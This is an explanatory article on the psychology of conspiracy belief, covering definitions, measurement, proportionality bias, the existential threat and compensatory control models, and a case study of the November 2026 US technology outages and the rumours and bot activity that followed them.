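# Conspiracy theories after distressing events: control, hidden plotters and beliefs about AI risk

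## What a conspiracy theory is and how belief in one is measured

A conspiracy theory explains an event or situation as the work of a secret plot by powerful actors with harmful aims. Well-known examples are the claims that the British secret service killed Diana, Princess of Wales, that the American government arranged the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the Apollo moon landings were a hoax. Conspiracy theories, some of which are true, often follow a death, an attack or an epidemic that has frightened or upset many people.

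Psychologists began to study belief in conspiracy theories in the 1990s, and most of their research dates from the past twenty years. They have proposed that people come to believe in hidden plotters when they lose control over their lives, that people readily see intention behind events, that a single powerful enemy is easier to live with than scattered dangers, and that secret knowledge makes people feel special. Researchers can test these explanations empirically, but whether the explanations bear on the truth of a belief is a philosophical question. It also arises for beliefs about artificial intelligence (AI), from rumours of secret plots by AI companies to the fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Both the empirical tests and the philosophical question depend on what researchers count as a conspiracy theory and how they measure belief in one.

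### The parts of the definition

The definition has five parts: several actors, secrecy, power, harmful intent, and an event or situation that needs explaining. Scholars disagree about how many of these are necessary. For *How conspiracy theories are defined*, Nefes, Martínez Escobar and González-Albo (2026) coded 107 definitions from academic articles. Intention appeared in 84%, a coalition of actors in 75%, secrecy in 72%, power in 41% and malice in 36%. About nine in ten definitions made no general claim about the quality of the evidence or reasoning behind conspiracy theories.

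The table applies the five parts to a true theory, a false one and a borderline case.

| Part | Watergate | A faked moon landing | A company hiding a product defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors | Campaign and White House officials, and the burglars | Space agency staff, astronauts and a film crew | Engineers, lawyers and managers |
| Secrecy | Hush money and obstruction of the police inquiry | Decades of silence by everyone involved | Unpublished test results |
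| Power | The president's staff | The US government | A large firm dealing with its customers |
| Harmful intent | Spying on political opponents | Deceiving the public | Profit, with injuries as a foreseeable side effect |
| Event or situation | A burglary at the Democratic Party's offices in 1972 | The Apollo films and photographs | A run of accidents |
| True? | Yes | No | Depends on the company |

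Douglas and Sutton (2023), in *What Are Conspiracy Theories?*, define a conspiracy theory as the belief that at least two actors have secretly coordinated to bring something about, and that the public ought to know of the plot but does not. By this definition, the belief that the Israeli intelligence service Mossad secretly planned the attacks of 11 September is a conspiracy theory, but the belief that al-Qaeda did is not, because the public accepts it. They would no longer apply the term to the suspicion that the White House was involved in Watergate, the scandal that ended Richard Nixon's presidency in 1974. That suspicion was unproven in the summer of 1972, but reporters, investigators and finally Nixon's own tape recordings confirmed it.

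Douglas and Sutton prefer this test to one based on truth because psychologists have no special means of finding out which plots are real. They admit that it is vague about how many people must accept a plot before it counts as public knowledge. The test also makes conspiracy theories in general look less reliable than suspicion of plots has been in practice, because a correct theory no longer counts as a conspiracy theory once enough people accept the proof. If the definition requires only the five parts, Watergate still counts as a conspiracy theory that turned out to be true.

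The theory that the moon landing was faked also has all five parts, and differs from Watergate only in the evidence. Scientists in many countries have studied the rocks that the astronauts brought back, and no participant in the supposed hoax has come forward with proof. Douglas and Sutton point out that a secret is more likely to leak with each additional conspirator and each additional year, which is one consideration in the dispute over whether conspiracy theories deserve suspicion as a class.

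The product defect is harder to classify. Managers who conceal a faulty part usually want to avoid the cost of a recall and have no wish to injure anyone. Their scheme fits the definition only if harmful intent includes knowingly accepting harm to others for their own benefit, as well as wanting to do harm. Nera and Schöpfer (2023), in *What is so special about conspiracy theories?*, object that the usual psychological definition leaves out theories that are not about events and includes every explanation that involves a plot. On their definition, a conspiracy theorist claims that someone is pervasively lying to the public about some aspect of reality so that a group can pursue a harmful and selfish agenda. Concealing one defect in one product hardly amounts to pervasive lying, though a whole industry's denial over decades that its product causes disease comes much closer.

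### Belief in one theory and conspiracy mentality

Researchers usually measure conspiracy belief, the acceptance of one or more conspiracy theories, by asking people to rate statements in a questionnaire. Some statements concern a particular theory, such as "The American moon landings were faked". This item comes from a scale by Patrick Leman and Marco Cinnirella, which *The Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale-5* reproduces. Respondents choose one of five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

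Researchers use other statements, which name no event, to try to measure conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to suspect secret plots. *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures* (Bruder, Haffke and colleagues, 2013) presented a five-item questionnaire for this purpose that many later studies have used. A typical item is "I think that there are secret organizations that greatly influence political decisions". Respondents rate the probability that it is true from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points.

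The two kinds of measure are closely related. Bruder and colleagues gave their five items, together with 33 statements about specific theories, to 7,673 online volunteers in Germany, the United States, Turkey, Britain and Ireland. Conspiracy mentality correlated with all 33 specific beliefs. The correlations (r), which measure how strongly two things vary together on a scale from -1 to 1, ranged from .37 to .76 and averaged .58. People who suspect plots in general therefore tend to accept particular ones, though not always. In a smaller study of 119 British students, the same researchers also measured paranormal belief, paranoid thinking and schizotypy, a mild tendency towards magical thinking and suspicion. Conspiracy mentality was the best predictor of 30 of the 33 beliefs. Belief in psychic powers was a better predictor of one of the other three, the belief that the moon landing was a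 hoax.

A high conspiracy mentality score does not by itself mean that a person is mistaken. English-speaking respondents gave an average probability of 80% to the claim that the public is never informed about many very important events, which is a defensible view. They gave 39% to the claim that government agencies closely monitor all citizens. The surveillance claim began to seem much less far-fetched in June 2013, two months after the questionnaire was published, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting telephone records in bulk.

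### Three kinds of motive

*The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories* (Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka, 2017) gives the most widely used account of why people accept conspiracy theories. It groups existing findings by the motive that a conspiracy theory might appear to satisfy.

Epistemic motives are wishes to understand the world and feel certain about it. A theory about a plot can explain many puzzling facts at once, and a believer can dismiss contrary evidence as disinformation spread by the plotters. Existential motives are wishes to be safe and to have control over one's surroundings. Someone who thinks they have identified the dangerous people may feel better protected from them. Social motives are wishes to think well of oneself and one's group. A group that has lost an election or fallen behind economically can blame sabotage and still see itself as competent and decent.

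Douglas and colleagues cite some evidence for each motive. Conspiracy belief is more common among people who think less analytically, who feel anxious or powerless, who belong to low-status groups, or who score high on narcissism, an inflated self-image that depends on other people's approval. The common idea is that the less a person's motives are satisfied elsewhere, the more attractive a conspiracy theory should be.

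Douglas and colleagues call their scheme a useful heuristic for classification, which is a fair description. Almost any unpleasant state of mind frustrates at least one of the three motives, so researchers should expect to find a correlation somewhere, and finding one is weak support for the scheme. The size of the correlation, and which frustration produces it, are more informative. Douglas and colleagues also note that political and corporate elites have repeatedly conspired against the public, and that conspiracy theories have helped to expose them. A frustrated person may therefore have both a motive for suspicion and good grounds for it.

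### Effect sizes and study designs

An effect size is a number for the strength of a relationship or the size of a difference. The correlation r suits studies in which researchers measure two things in the same people, such as anxiety and conspiracy belief. A value of 0 means that there is no linear relationship, and 1 means that the two rise together in perfect step. For a comparison between two groups, researchers more often report d, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average. If people in a threatening condition score half a standard deviation higher on conspiracy belief than people in a neutral one, d is 0.5. With two groups of equal size, one measure converts into the other:

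r = d / √(d² + 4)

Whether an effect size is evidence of cause depends on how the study was designed. If a survey that questions each person once finds that anxious people believe more conspiracy theories, anxiety may have led to the belief, the belief may have made people anxious, or something else, such as unemployment, may have caused both. Douglas and Sutton name heavy reliance on such surveys as a main weakness of the field.

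In an experiment, researchers assign people at random to different conditions, for example by asking half of them to recall a time when they felt helpless. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in other respects, so a reliable difference in conspiracy belief afterwards is an effect of the task. But the tasks are usually mild and their effects short-lived, and a slightly higher rating in a questionnaire is very different from devotion to a theory. Strong believers rarely take part. Douglas and Sutton observe that researchers hope to explain entrenched conviction but mostly test people whose attitudes range from dismissal to moderate sympathy.

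Panel studies follow the same people over months or years, so researchers can check whether a person's belief rises before or after they become more anxious than usual. A single survey or a ten-minute task cannot show this order of events in ordinary life. The order does not prove causation, because something else in the person's life may have changed at the same time.

### What the pooled evidence amounts to

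The broadest test of the three-motive framework is *Reasons to Believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically combines 971 effect sizes from 279 independent studies with 137,406 participants. Its collection of studies ended in July 2020, so most research on the COVID-19 pandemic is missing. The average correlation with conspiracy belief was .14 for epistemic motives, .16 for existential motives and .16 for social motives. By the benchmarks the paper adopted, .10 is small, .20 medium and .30 large.

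Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. Variance is the average squared difference between people's scores and the mean score. For r = .16, the share is .16 × .16 = .0256, or about 2.6%. Predicting each participant's level of conspiracy belief from how frustrated their existential motives were would therefore make the squared errors about 2.6% smaller on average than guessing the mean for everyone.

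A correlation of .16 is a poor basis for judging an individual. If scores on both measures follow the usual bell curve, about 55% of people with above-average frustration would also have above-average conspiracy belief, compared with 45% of the less frustrated. In a country of many millions, that gap could still matter. The 2.6% is a share of the variation in belief between people. It does not mean that frustration makes up 2.6% of anyone's belief, or that 2.6% of believers hold their views because of it. Politics, upbringing, the evidence people have seen and the imprecision of questionnaires all contribute to the remaining 97.4%. If both questionnaires had a reliability of .80, a typical value, an observed correlation of .16 would correspond to .20 between the underlying traits, and the share of variance would rise to 4%. The shares for the three motives cannot be added together, because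 people who feel unsafe often feel uncertain and undervalued as well.

The evidence for causation is weaker than the averages suggest. Only 48 of the studies were experiments, and their effects were roughly half as large as those in correlational studies, which means they explained about a quarter as much of the variance. For social motives, Biddlestone and colleagues found a reliable relationship only in correlational studies, and nobody had yet run an experiment on motives concerning a group's image.

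The studies behind these averages also differed widely in their results. Biddlestone and colleagues calculated prediction intervals, which estimate the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, and around 90% of these ran from negative to positive values. Some of this variation comes from grouping different things under each heading. Epistemic motives, for instance, include poor reasoning ability, which Biddlestone and colleagues concede is not strictly a motive. Among existential motives, low control over one's personal life had no clear relationship with conspiracy belief, whereas seeing the world as a dangerous place had a very strong one. Part of that strong correlation may come from measuring nearly the same attitude twice, because a person who thinks society is full of people with bad intentions has already accepted much of what a conspiracy questionnaire covers.

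## Why large and frightening events attract conspiracy theories

If people who see the world as dangerous are more likely to believe in plots, conspiracy theories should become more common when something terrible happens. Van Prooijen and Douglas describe several historical examples of this in *Conspiracy theories as part of history* (2017). In AD 64 a fire burned for almost a week and destroyed most of Rome. Rumours spread that the emperor Nero and his associates had started it so that he could rebuild the city as he liked, although he had been out of town when it began. Nero in turn blamed the Christians, many of whom were crucified or burned to death. Medieval Europeans accused Jews of causing the plague, and Adolf Hitler attributed Germany's defeat in the First World War to a Jewish plot. Van Prooijen and Douglas conclude that social crises almost always lead people to conspiracy theories.

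Conspiracy theories also appear when nothing terrible has happened, so these examples cannot settle the matter. The moon landing was a triumph for the United States, yet some Americans think it was a hoax. Van Prooijen and Douglas answer that these people feel their nation is in crisis because they believe a powerful government is deceiving it. But that answer fits anyone who suspects a government of deception, which makes the claim about crises very hard to refute.

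The political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Joseph Parent, whose work van Prooijen and Douglas summarise, looked for conspiracy theories in a random sample of 104,803 readers' letters that the *New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* printed between 1890 and 2010. The share of letters containing them fluctuated but did not rise over the 120 years. It peaked shortly before 1900, when large companies were rapidly gaining power, and again in the late 1940s and early 1950s, when Americans feared communist infiltration. Neither peak fell in the Great Depression or during a world war. The letters therefore link conspiracy theories more clearly to unease about who holds power than to the scale of a disaster, though they include only what two newspapers' editors chose to print.

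### Experiments on proportionality bias

Proportionality bias is the tendency to expect a large event to have a large cause. Psychologists test for it by giving people stories that differ only in their outcome, because real events differ in more than size. An assassination, for example, also gets more press coverage than an ordinary crime, and more people have a motive for it.

In the earliest of these experiments, by McCauley and Jacques (1979), participants read about a gunman who shot at a president. In one version the president died, and in the other the shot missed. People who read that the president had died were more likely to suspect a conspiracy. Leman and Cinnirella, in *A major event has a major cause* (2007), found the same with 64 participants, who read one of four versions of a similar story and rated how likely eight statements about it were to be true. The effect was unrelated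 to participants' belief in real-world conspiracy theories, although strong believers were more inclined to doubt the reported details. Proportionality bias may therefore be a habit of reasoning that believers and sceptics share, but a study of only 64 people could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two groups.

People can also infer something about an assassin from the fact that he succeeded, so these results need not reflect a bias. LeBoeuf and Norton (2012), in *Consequence-Cause Matching*, tried to avoid this problem by keeping the event the same and changing only its later consequences, which depended on somebody else's decision. In one story, a student's computer crashes and he loses an important paper. His professor either refuses an extension, which costs him his degree and a job offer, or grants one, and all is well. In another, an assassin kills the president of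 a small, peaceful country. A British newspaper then criticises the dead man, which leads to terrorist attacks on Britain, and the British prime minister's response either starts a world war or calms the situation. Each participant read one version and chose between two possible causes of the original event. The table gives the results from a 2010 draft of LeBoeuf and Norton's paper.

| Event | Later outcome: large or small | Large cause on offer | Chose it after large outcome | Chose it after small outcome | Participants |
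|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer crash | Lost job, or job as planned | A worldwide virus (not a faulty fan) | 73% | 56% | 129 |
| Fictional assassination | World war, or peace | A government conspiracy (not a lone gunman) | 76% | 54% | 74 |
| Assassination of John F. Kennedy | Longer Vietnam War, or no effect on the war | A conspiracy | 75% | 64% | 224 |
| Disease that infects every animal in a zoo | Most animals die, or only a few | A bear (not a rabbit) brought it in | 36% | 20% | 130 |

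All four differences are in the same direction, and the one about the zoo is hard to explain except as a feeling that big effects go with big things. The differences are modest, with correlations from about .13 for the Kennedy story to .23 for the fictional assassination. More than half of the participants chose a conspiracy even when the outcome was small, so the size of the outcome accounts for a gap of 11 to 22 percentage points and leaves most of the suspicion unexplained.

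The statistics also leave some room for doubt. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the outcome had no effect, and researchers conventionally treat values below .05 as statistically significant. The p-values for these four comparisons lie between .04 and .055. When an effect is real and the samples are large enough to detect it reliably, some p-values are usually much lower.

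Later tests have had mixed results. Van Prooijen and Van Dijk (2014), in *When consequence size predicts belief in conspiracy theories*, ran five studies. In two, participants read that the opposition leader of an African country had been in a car crash, and they suspected a conspiracy more strongly if he died than if he survived. Together, the five studies supported the prediction that the effect is strongest among people who take the perspective of the group the event harms. On that account, a foreign politician's death is a small event for most readers until they imagine being one of the politician's compatriots. But Brotherton (2013), in a doctoral thesis on the psychology of conspiracy belief, found no support for the prediction that proportionality bias would influence how people explained an unfamiliar event.

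An event's size may matter less than how well the official explanation fits it. In *The Psychological Origins of Conspiracy Theory Beliefs*, Vonasch, Dore and Felicite (2022) varied the size of an event and of its official cause in two experiments with 577 people. Participants doubted the official account more when the event was large and when its official cause was small, and this doubt accounted statistically for their greater belief in the conspiracy theory. Vonasch and colleagues also examined the 78 most popular conspiracy theories on Reddit and judged that nearly all concerned important events with unsatisfyingly small official causes. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because knowing that many people rejected an official cause can easily make it look unsatisfying.

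Large events are also usually rare, and rarity may have its own effect. The psychology news site PsyPost described five experiments with 2,254 people in which Marko Kovic and a colleague found that people were more drawn to conspiratorial explanations when an event was improbable.

### When a large event is evidence of a large cause

It is often sensible to expect a large event to have a large cause. A deep crater is evidence of a heavy meteorite, and a sudden rise in deaths across a whole city is better evidence of an epidemic than of individual bad luck. The same reasoning can justify suspecting a plot when a president is killed. LeBoeuf and Norton mention that conspiracies may seem more effective than lone gunmen. If they are, the president's death should raise the probability of a conspiracy.

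Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the increase:

odds of a plot after the outcome = odds before × (probability of the outcome if there was a plot ÷ probability of the outcome if there was a lone attacker)

Suppose, for illustration, that groups carry out one in five attacks on presidents and kill their target 60% of the time, while lone attackers do so 30% of the time. Before anyone knows the outcome, the odds of a plot are 1 to 4. If the president dies, the odds double (60 ÷ 30 = 2) to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. If the president survives, the odds are multiplied by 40 ÷ 70, and the probability falls from 20% to 12.5%. A participant in McCauley and Jacques's experiment could have reasoned this way and given the answers that look like bias.

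An outcome that is equally likely under both explanations has a multiplier of 1 and should not change our belief in either. The lost job is such an outcome, since a professor's leniency has nothing to do with what broke the computer. So is the world war, because no plotter could have foreseen that a newspaper article would provoke it. The Kennedy story is less clear, because if the assassination prolonged the Vietnam War, people who wanted a longer war had a motive for it, and a motive is some evidence of a plot. The experiments are therefore evidence of a real bias, but a weaker one than the full set of findings might suggest.

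The expectation that large events have large causes is least reliable where a small problem can spread. A single virus particle can start a pandemic, and one broken component can stop a network that thousands of other machines depend on. In such cases, the official explanation will seem too small even when it is correct.

### The existential threat model

Proportionality bias can make people look for a large cause, but it does not explain why they settle on a plot instead of, say, a large accident. The psychologist Jan-Willem van Prooijen offers an answer in *An Existential Threat Model of Conspiracy Theories* (2020). Existential threat here means anxiety or uncertainty, often because of a distressing event in society. The model has four steps:

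1. A distressing event makes people feel anxious or uncertain.
2. These feelings make them try harder to understand what happened.
3. If a hostile group is on their minds, they may explain the event as that group's plot. Without such a group, they look for another explanation.
4. The conspiracy theory does not reduce the anxiety. It adds a new danger, the plotters, which encourages further conspiracy theories and over time a general conspiracy mentality.

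Van Prooijen designed the model to explain why frightening events can increase support for the groups that conspiracy theorists accuse, especially governments, while also encouraging conspiracy theories about them. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, about half of Americans approved of President George W. Bush's job performance. Within two weeks of the attacks, 90% did, according to Gallup. The attacks also gave rise to the theory that Bush's government had arranged them. According to the model, both reactions begin with the same fear. Most Americans saw al-Qaeda as the enemy and the government as their protector, so they rallied behind the president. People who already regarded the government as hostile could suspect it instead.

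An experiment by Van Prooijen and Jostmann (2013), in *Belief in conspiracy theories*, bears on the third step. Participants received information about the morality of oil companies and then judged whether the companies had helped to plan the Iraq war. The information influenced their answers only if the researchers had first made them think about uncertainty. A second study, with an invented newspaper article about a politician's fatal car accident, had similar results. Distrust and uncertainty thus seem to work together, as the model requires. But the pattern could arise either because uncertainty increases suspicion of companies that seem immoral or because it increases trust in companies that seem decent. The latter would be a small-scale version of rallying behind a government.

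The model is weak because it can accommodate almost any result after the fact. If trust in the government rises after a disaster, a researcher can say that the government was not the hostile group on people's minds, and can say the opposite if conspiracy theories spread. To test the model properly, researchers would need to ask people before a crisis which groups they distrust, then use the answers to predict who will suspect a plot.

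### The technology outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large computer systems in the United States failed within about a week. Microsoft's email and other office services failed first. On Friday 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped all departures nationwide. The following Monday, JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble using their accounts, and United Airlines briefly delayed its flights. Apple, Bank of America, the software company Workday and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had outages.

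Reports differ on the date of the grounding and whether it came before Microsoft's outage. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), a summary of a *Guardian* article by the Bangladeshi outlet bdnews24, wrongly dates the grounding to 12 November and places Microsoft's outage several days later. Giaritelli's *FAA reveals how botched router upgrade cascaded into nationwide ground stop* (2026) and Aero Crew News' *FAA Chief Details How Arkansas Router Installation Triggered Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), which both cover the FAA administrator's testimony to Congress, give the date as 13 November. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by Political Wire in *Cascade of Outages Triggers Conspiracy Theories* (2026), confirms that Microsoft's outage came first. The grounding lasted four or five hours. Airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights on the Friday alone,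 and Richardson's *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (2026) puts the total at nearly 20,000.

The explanation of the grounding became more precise over two and a half weeks. On the day, *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (CBS News, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said a network update had caused a reboot and a crash. By Monday the FAA was describing a flood of data, with 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, as Scribner reported in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (2026). The flood disrupted radar feeds and radio contact with aircraft at more than half of the 22 centres that handle high-altitude flights. Investigators traced it to two possible sites, a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, and a radar station in Amarillo, Texas. L3Harris, which runs the network, blocked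 traffic from both, and the system stabilised. On 1 December the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that technicians had installed a new router on a flawed fibre-optic line in El Dorado, according to AP's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026). Giaritelli adds that they also misconfigured it.

The other explanations were also undramatic. Most of those in the table come from *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026). The other two, the FAA's and the NSA's, come from *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026), which attributes the NSA explanation to the US director of national intelligence.

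| System | What happened | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Users lost access to email and other services for more than 12 hours | A months-old bug, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity |
| FAA network | No departures nationwide for four or five hours | A badly installed router on a flawed fibre-optic line |
| JPMorgan Chase | Some customers could not use banking services | An internal bug that delayed transactions with other banks |
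| United Airlines | Brief delay to departing flights | A technology problem, with no further detail |
| NSA | An outage of its systems | Work to patch security flaws |

Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the government had "zero evidence" of a connection, according to Waldvogel's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026). There may have been an indirect one. AI tools had recently found many security flaws, and organisations were hurrying to repair them, which can itself cause breakdowns. In *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, Mathis (2026) cites experts who attribute most of the failures to such repairs. Bank chief executives and the NSA gave Congress the same explanation, according to a *Washington Sun* report that Mathis cites. Repairs do not explain every case, since the FAA's trouble began with a badly installed router. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer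 whom Walker interviewed, said that the incidents had very little in common and that failures had spread through networks in this way for decades.

Many people online had already found a more dramatic explanation. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had scheduled a test of the national alert system for the afternoon of Tuesday 17 November. Fact-checkers at the broadcaster France 24, cited in Wilkins's *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day* (2026), identified the test as the apparent source of a rumour that a global blackout would begin that day. An anonymous cryptocurrency account called Whale News Daily warned that the internet and the banks would shut down and that people would wake to find their accounts empty. Short videos in French and Russian spread the warning and pointed to Microsoft's outage. A Facebook video with more than 57,000 likes told viewers that someone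 had scheduled an attack on technology for 17 November, perhaps an electromagnetic pulse, a power grid failure or an "AI takeover". Some people in the United States and Britain bought generators and emergency supplies. No global blackout occurred that day.

Some people also blamed the grounding on a new AI tool at the FAA, or Microsoft's failure on recent layoffs. A fake statement attributed to Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, prompted talk of North Korean and Russian hackers. But the most popular idea, according to *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026), was that all the failures were connected. More than half of the posts about Chase's outage linked it to others. This fits the research on proportionality, since a router fault is already a small cause for 20,000 cancelled flights, and it looks even smaller when people treat the grounding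 as one part of a national breakdown.

Senator Josh Hawley had the same intuition, saying that it would be "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world" if the outages were unconnected. *Hawley calls for Congress to be briefed on outages affecting consumers* (Saul, 2026) reported his request for a briefing. His remark allows for an innocent connection, such as the rush to repair software, so it is not a conspiracy theory, but it exaggerates how unusual the week was. Downdetector, a website that collects reports of technical problems, received nearly 6 million from the United States in the seven days to 16 November, its highest weekly total in a year. But over the past 30 days it had counted only three major outages, compared with a typical five. The number of reports depends on how many people a failure affects, so a few faults in very widely used services can produce a record week.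 The public's impression of the week came largely from the size of the services that failed, which is a separate question from how often failures cluster by chance.

### How much of the suspicion came from bots

Experiments measure what people think after reading a story, but online it is often unclear whether a person wrote a post. PeakMetrics, a company that monitors social media, analysed posts about six of the outages, using software to identify conspiracy theories and likely bots (automated accounts). Sabin reported that suspected bots wrote about 30% of the posts that promoted conspiracy theories. The share was 26% for Microsoft's outage, 31% for Bank of America's and 34% for Workday's.

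These figures are less dramatic than they sound, because bots also write many ordinary posts. For Workday's outage, suspected bots wrote 34% of the posts that promoted conspiracy theories and 27% of the posts that didn't. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 posts about an outage promoted conspiracy theories. At the Workday rates, bots would have written 68 of the 200 and 216 of the other 800. Without any bots, 132 of the remaining 716 posts would be conspiratorial, or 18% instead of 20%. The bots would have added considerably to the number of conspiratorial posts but hardly changed their share of the conversation. This calculation assumes the software's classifications are correct, and it leaves out people who posted a theory because they had seen it from a bot.

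The timing of speculative posts gives some support to the psychological explanations. On the second day of Microsoft's outage, after more than 12 hours of disruption, the number of speculative posts nearly tripled, and almost one post in five offered an alternative explanation. Sabin attributes the growth to the lack of a clear official account, as the existential threat model would predict. But the outage was also bigger by then, with more people affected and more news coverage, so proportionality bias or a general increase in posting could explain some of the rise. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need the total number of posts on each day and data from an outage of similar length that the company explained immediately.

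Because bots published some of the conspiratorial posts, the number of posts can't be used to infer how many people were frightened. A bot has no anxiety to relieve, and its operator may not believe what it posts. PeakMetrics told Sabin that most of the bot activity was an attempt to game the platforms' algorithms, and that a small number of accounts were aligned with foreign states. A purely psychological account describes the audience for conspiracy theories but omits the people who supply them. The two groups are connected, because frightened readers are more useful to anyone seeking attention. Whale News Daily, for instance, followed its warning about empty bank accounts with advice to hold cryptocurrency on an offline device.

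## Loss of control as a cause of conspiracy belief

Travellers stuck at an airport during the grounding of November 2026 could do nothing to get their planes moving. Many psychologists think this sort of helplessness makes belief in a hidden plot attractive. According to their theory of compensatory control, people who lose personal control look for order elsewhere, for example in a god, a government or a powerful enemy. Believing that plotters arrange disasters makes the world seem hostile, but also less random. By 2017 the theory had enough experimental support for Douglas and colleagues to cite it in their account of existential motives, but most of the larger experiments published since then have found no effect.

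### The hypothesis as a causal chain

The psychologist Aaron Kay and colleagues proposed the general theory in 2008. Applying it to conspiracy theories involves four claims, each of which could be false even if the others were true.

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| A distressing event makes people feel less in control of their lives | People who went through it feel as much in control as before |
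| Feeling less in control makes people want a more orderly world | Their desire for order does not change |
| People who want more order turn to something outside themselves that seems to provide it | Their faith in a controlling god, a government or another source of order does not grow |
| A conspiracy theory can provide this order | Belief in conspiracy theories does not grow, or grows just as much for theories in which nobody is in control |

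The hypothesis also implies that believers should feel some relief afterwards, which is a separate question with its own evidence.

The claim about conspiracy theories seems the least plausible of the four at first sight. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, point out that a god or a competent government offers order without malice, whereas plotters mean harm and people who believe in them risk ridicule. Believing a conspiracy theory also means believing that the institutions you rely on are a sham, which could easily make the world seem less orderly. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that a plot is better than no explanation. If so, conspiracy theories should appeal mainly to people who have nothing better to turn to, which researchers can also test.

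### The founding experiments

Whitson and Galinsky (2008) made the idea famous with their experiments in *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception*. They predicted that people who lack control would see patterns that are not there, including conspiracies, superstitions and images in visual noise.

They used three methods to reduce people's sense of control. In one, participants tried to solve puzzles but received random feedback, so nothing they did made success more likely. In another, participants read that the stock market was volatile. The third method, which later researchers copied most often, is the recall task, in which one group writes about a time they had no control and another writes about a time they had full control. The recall task is cheap and harmless, but it changes only what people are thinking about, not their actual circumstances.

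The puzzles provided evidence that losing control makes people want order. Participants who received random feedback scored 44.9 on a questionnaire about their need for structure, compared with 38.2 for those who received no feedback. Only 29 people took part, and the p-value was .045.

In the main experiment on conspiracies, 25 people recalled a threatening situation in which they either had or had not been in control. They then read ambiguous stories and judged whether several people had coordinated to bring about the outcome. The group that had lacked control gave an average rating of 4.42, and the other group 3.50, a difference of almost 0.9 standard deviations. Independent raters found the two groups' memories equally threatening, so Whitson and Galinsky concluded that lack of control, and not threat alone, had caused the difference in ratings.

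Another experiment, with 50 people, tested whether reassurance would remove the effect. Some participants recalled a lack of control and then filled in a questionnaire about a value that mattered to them, a standard way of making people feel more secure. They suspected conspiracies no more than people who had skipped the recall task (4.18 and 4.20). Participants whose questionnaire was about an unimportant value suspected more (4.76). The planned comparison had a p-value of .04, but a general test of differences among the three groups gave .13. The strongest evidence comes from a further experiment with 86 people, described in a footnote, which had a p-value of .002.

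Whitson and Galinsky acknowledged that their samples were small, but argued that the effects must be large to have reached significance. This argument is weaker than it looks, because in a sample of 25 only a large observed difference can be significant. If the true effect is small, the experiments that happen to reach significance will exaggerate it.

Two experiments in a later article, *Lacking Control*, also complicate the interpretation. People who lacked control in bad circumstances saw more illusory patterns, as Whitson and Galinsky would expect, but those who lacked it in pleasant circumstances saw far fewer than people with full control. If the need for order were the whole explanation, lacking control should have had the same effect in both cases.

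A comparison between people who recall having control and people who recall lacking it cannot show which memory changed their beliefs. Van Prooijen and Acker (2015), in *The influence of control on belief in conspiracy theories*, therefore added a neutral group and found that affirming people's control lowered conspiracy belief below the neutral level. According to Oaklander (2015), in *Here's Why People Believe In Conspiracy Theories*, 119 people took part, and the conspiracy theory concerned a construction project in Amsterdam that had damaged the foundations of many houses.

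The statements about the project included accusations that city council members had taken money from construction companies. Stojanov and colleagues object that these accusations describe ordinary corruption. The accusations do meet the five-part definition of a conspiracy theory, since several powerful people would have secretly enriched themselves at the public's expense. But believing in a bribed council takes much less suspicion than believing in a secret world government, so a result for one belief may not hold for the other.

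Van Prooijen and Acker's other study examined a real threat outside the laboratory. In the last months of 1999, many Americans worried that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium because their software stored years as two digits. In a large national survey, people who were more afraid of this "millennium bug" were also more likely to believe in a range of conspiracy theories, including ones about the Kennedy assassination and a UFO cover-up. This correlation doesn't show that fear caused the beliefs. Experts and officials were telling the public that they were repairing the software, so a person who habitually disbelieves officials would have been both more afraid of the bug and more inclined to believe in cover-ups.

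### Larger experiments

Stojanov and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect in six online experiments and analysed the answers of 1,712 American participants. Most used the recall task, with wording taken directly from Whitson and Galinsky. A neutral group wrote about the previous night's dinner, and experiments 1, 2 and 5 also included a group that recalled having control. The table gives average belief on a scale from 1 to 7, except for experiment 4, which used a scale from 1 to 9.

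| Experiment | People analysed | Main feature | Belief after recalling lost control | Belief in neutral group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 272 | Standard recall task, general statements about plots | 3.66 | 3.99 |
| 2 | 271 | A list of ten uncontrollable situations instead of one memory | 3.96 | 3.77 |
| 3 | 195 | No questions about feelings of control | 3.33 | 3.19 |
| 4 | 192 | Fifteen specific conspiracy theories | 3.27 | 3.31 |
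| 5 | 281 | Theories with and without a plotter who seeks control | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 6, incompetent government | 242 | A text about the response to Hurricane Katrina | 4.16 | 4.08 |
| 6, competent government | 259 | A text about the response to Hurricane Irma | 3.98 | 4.15 |

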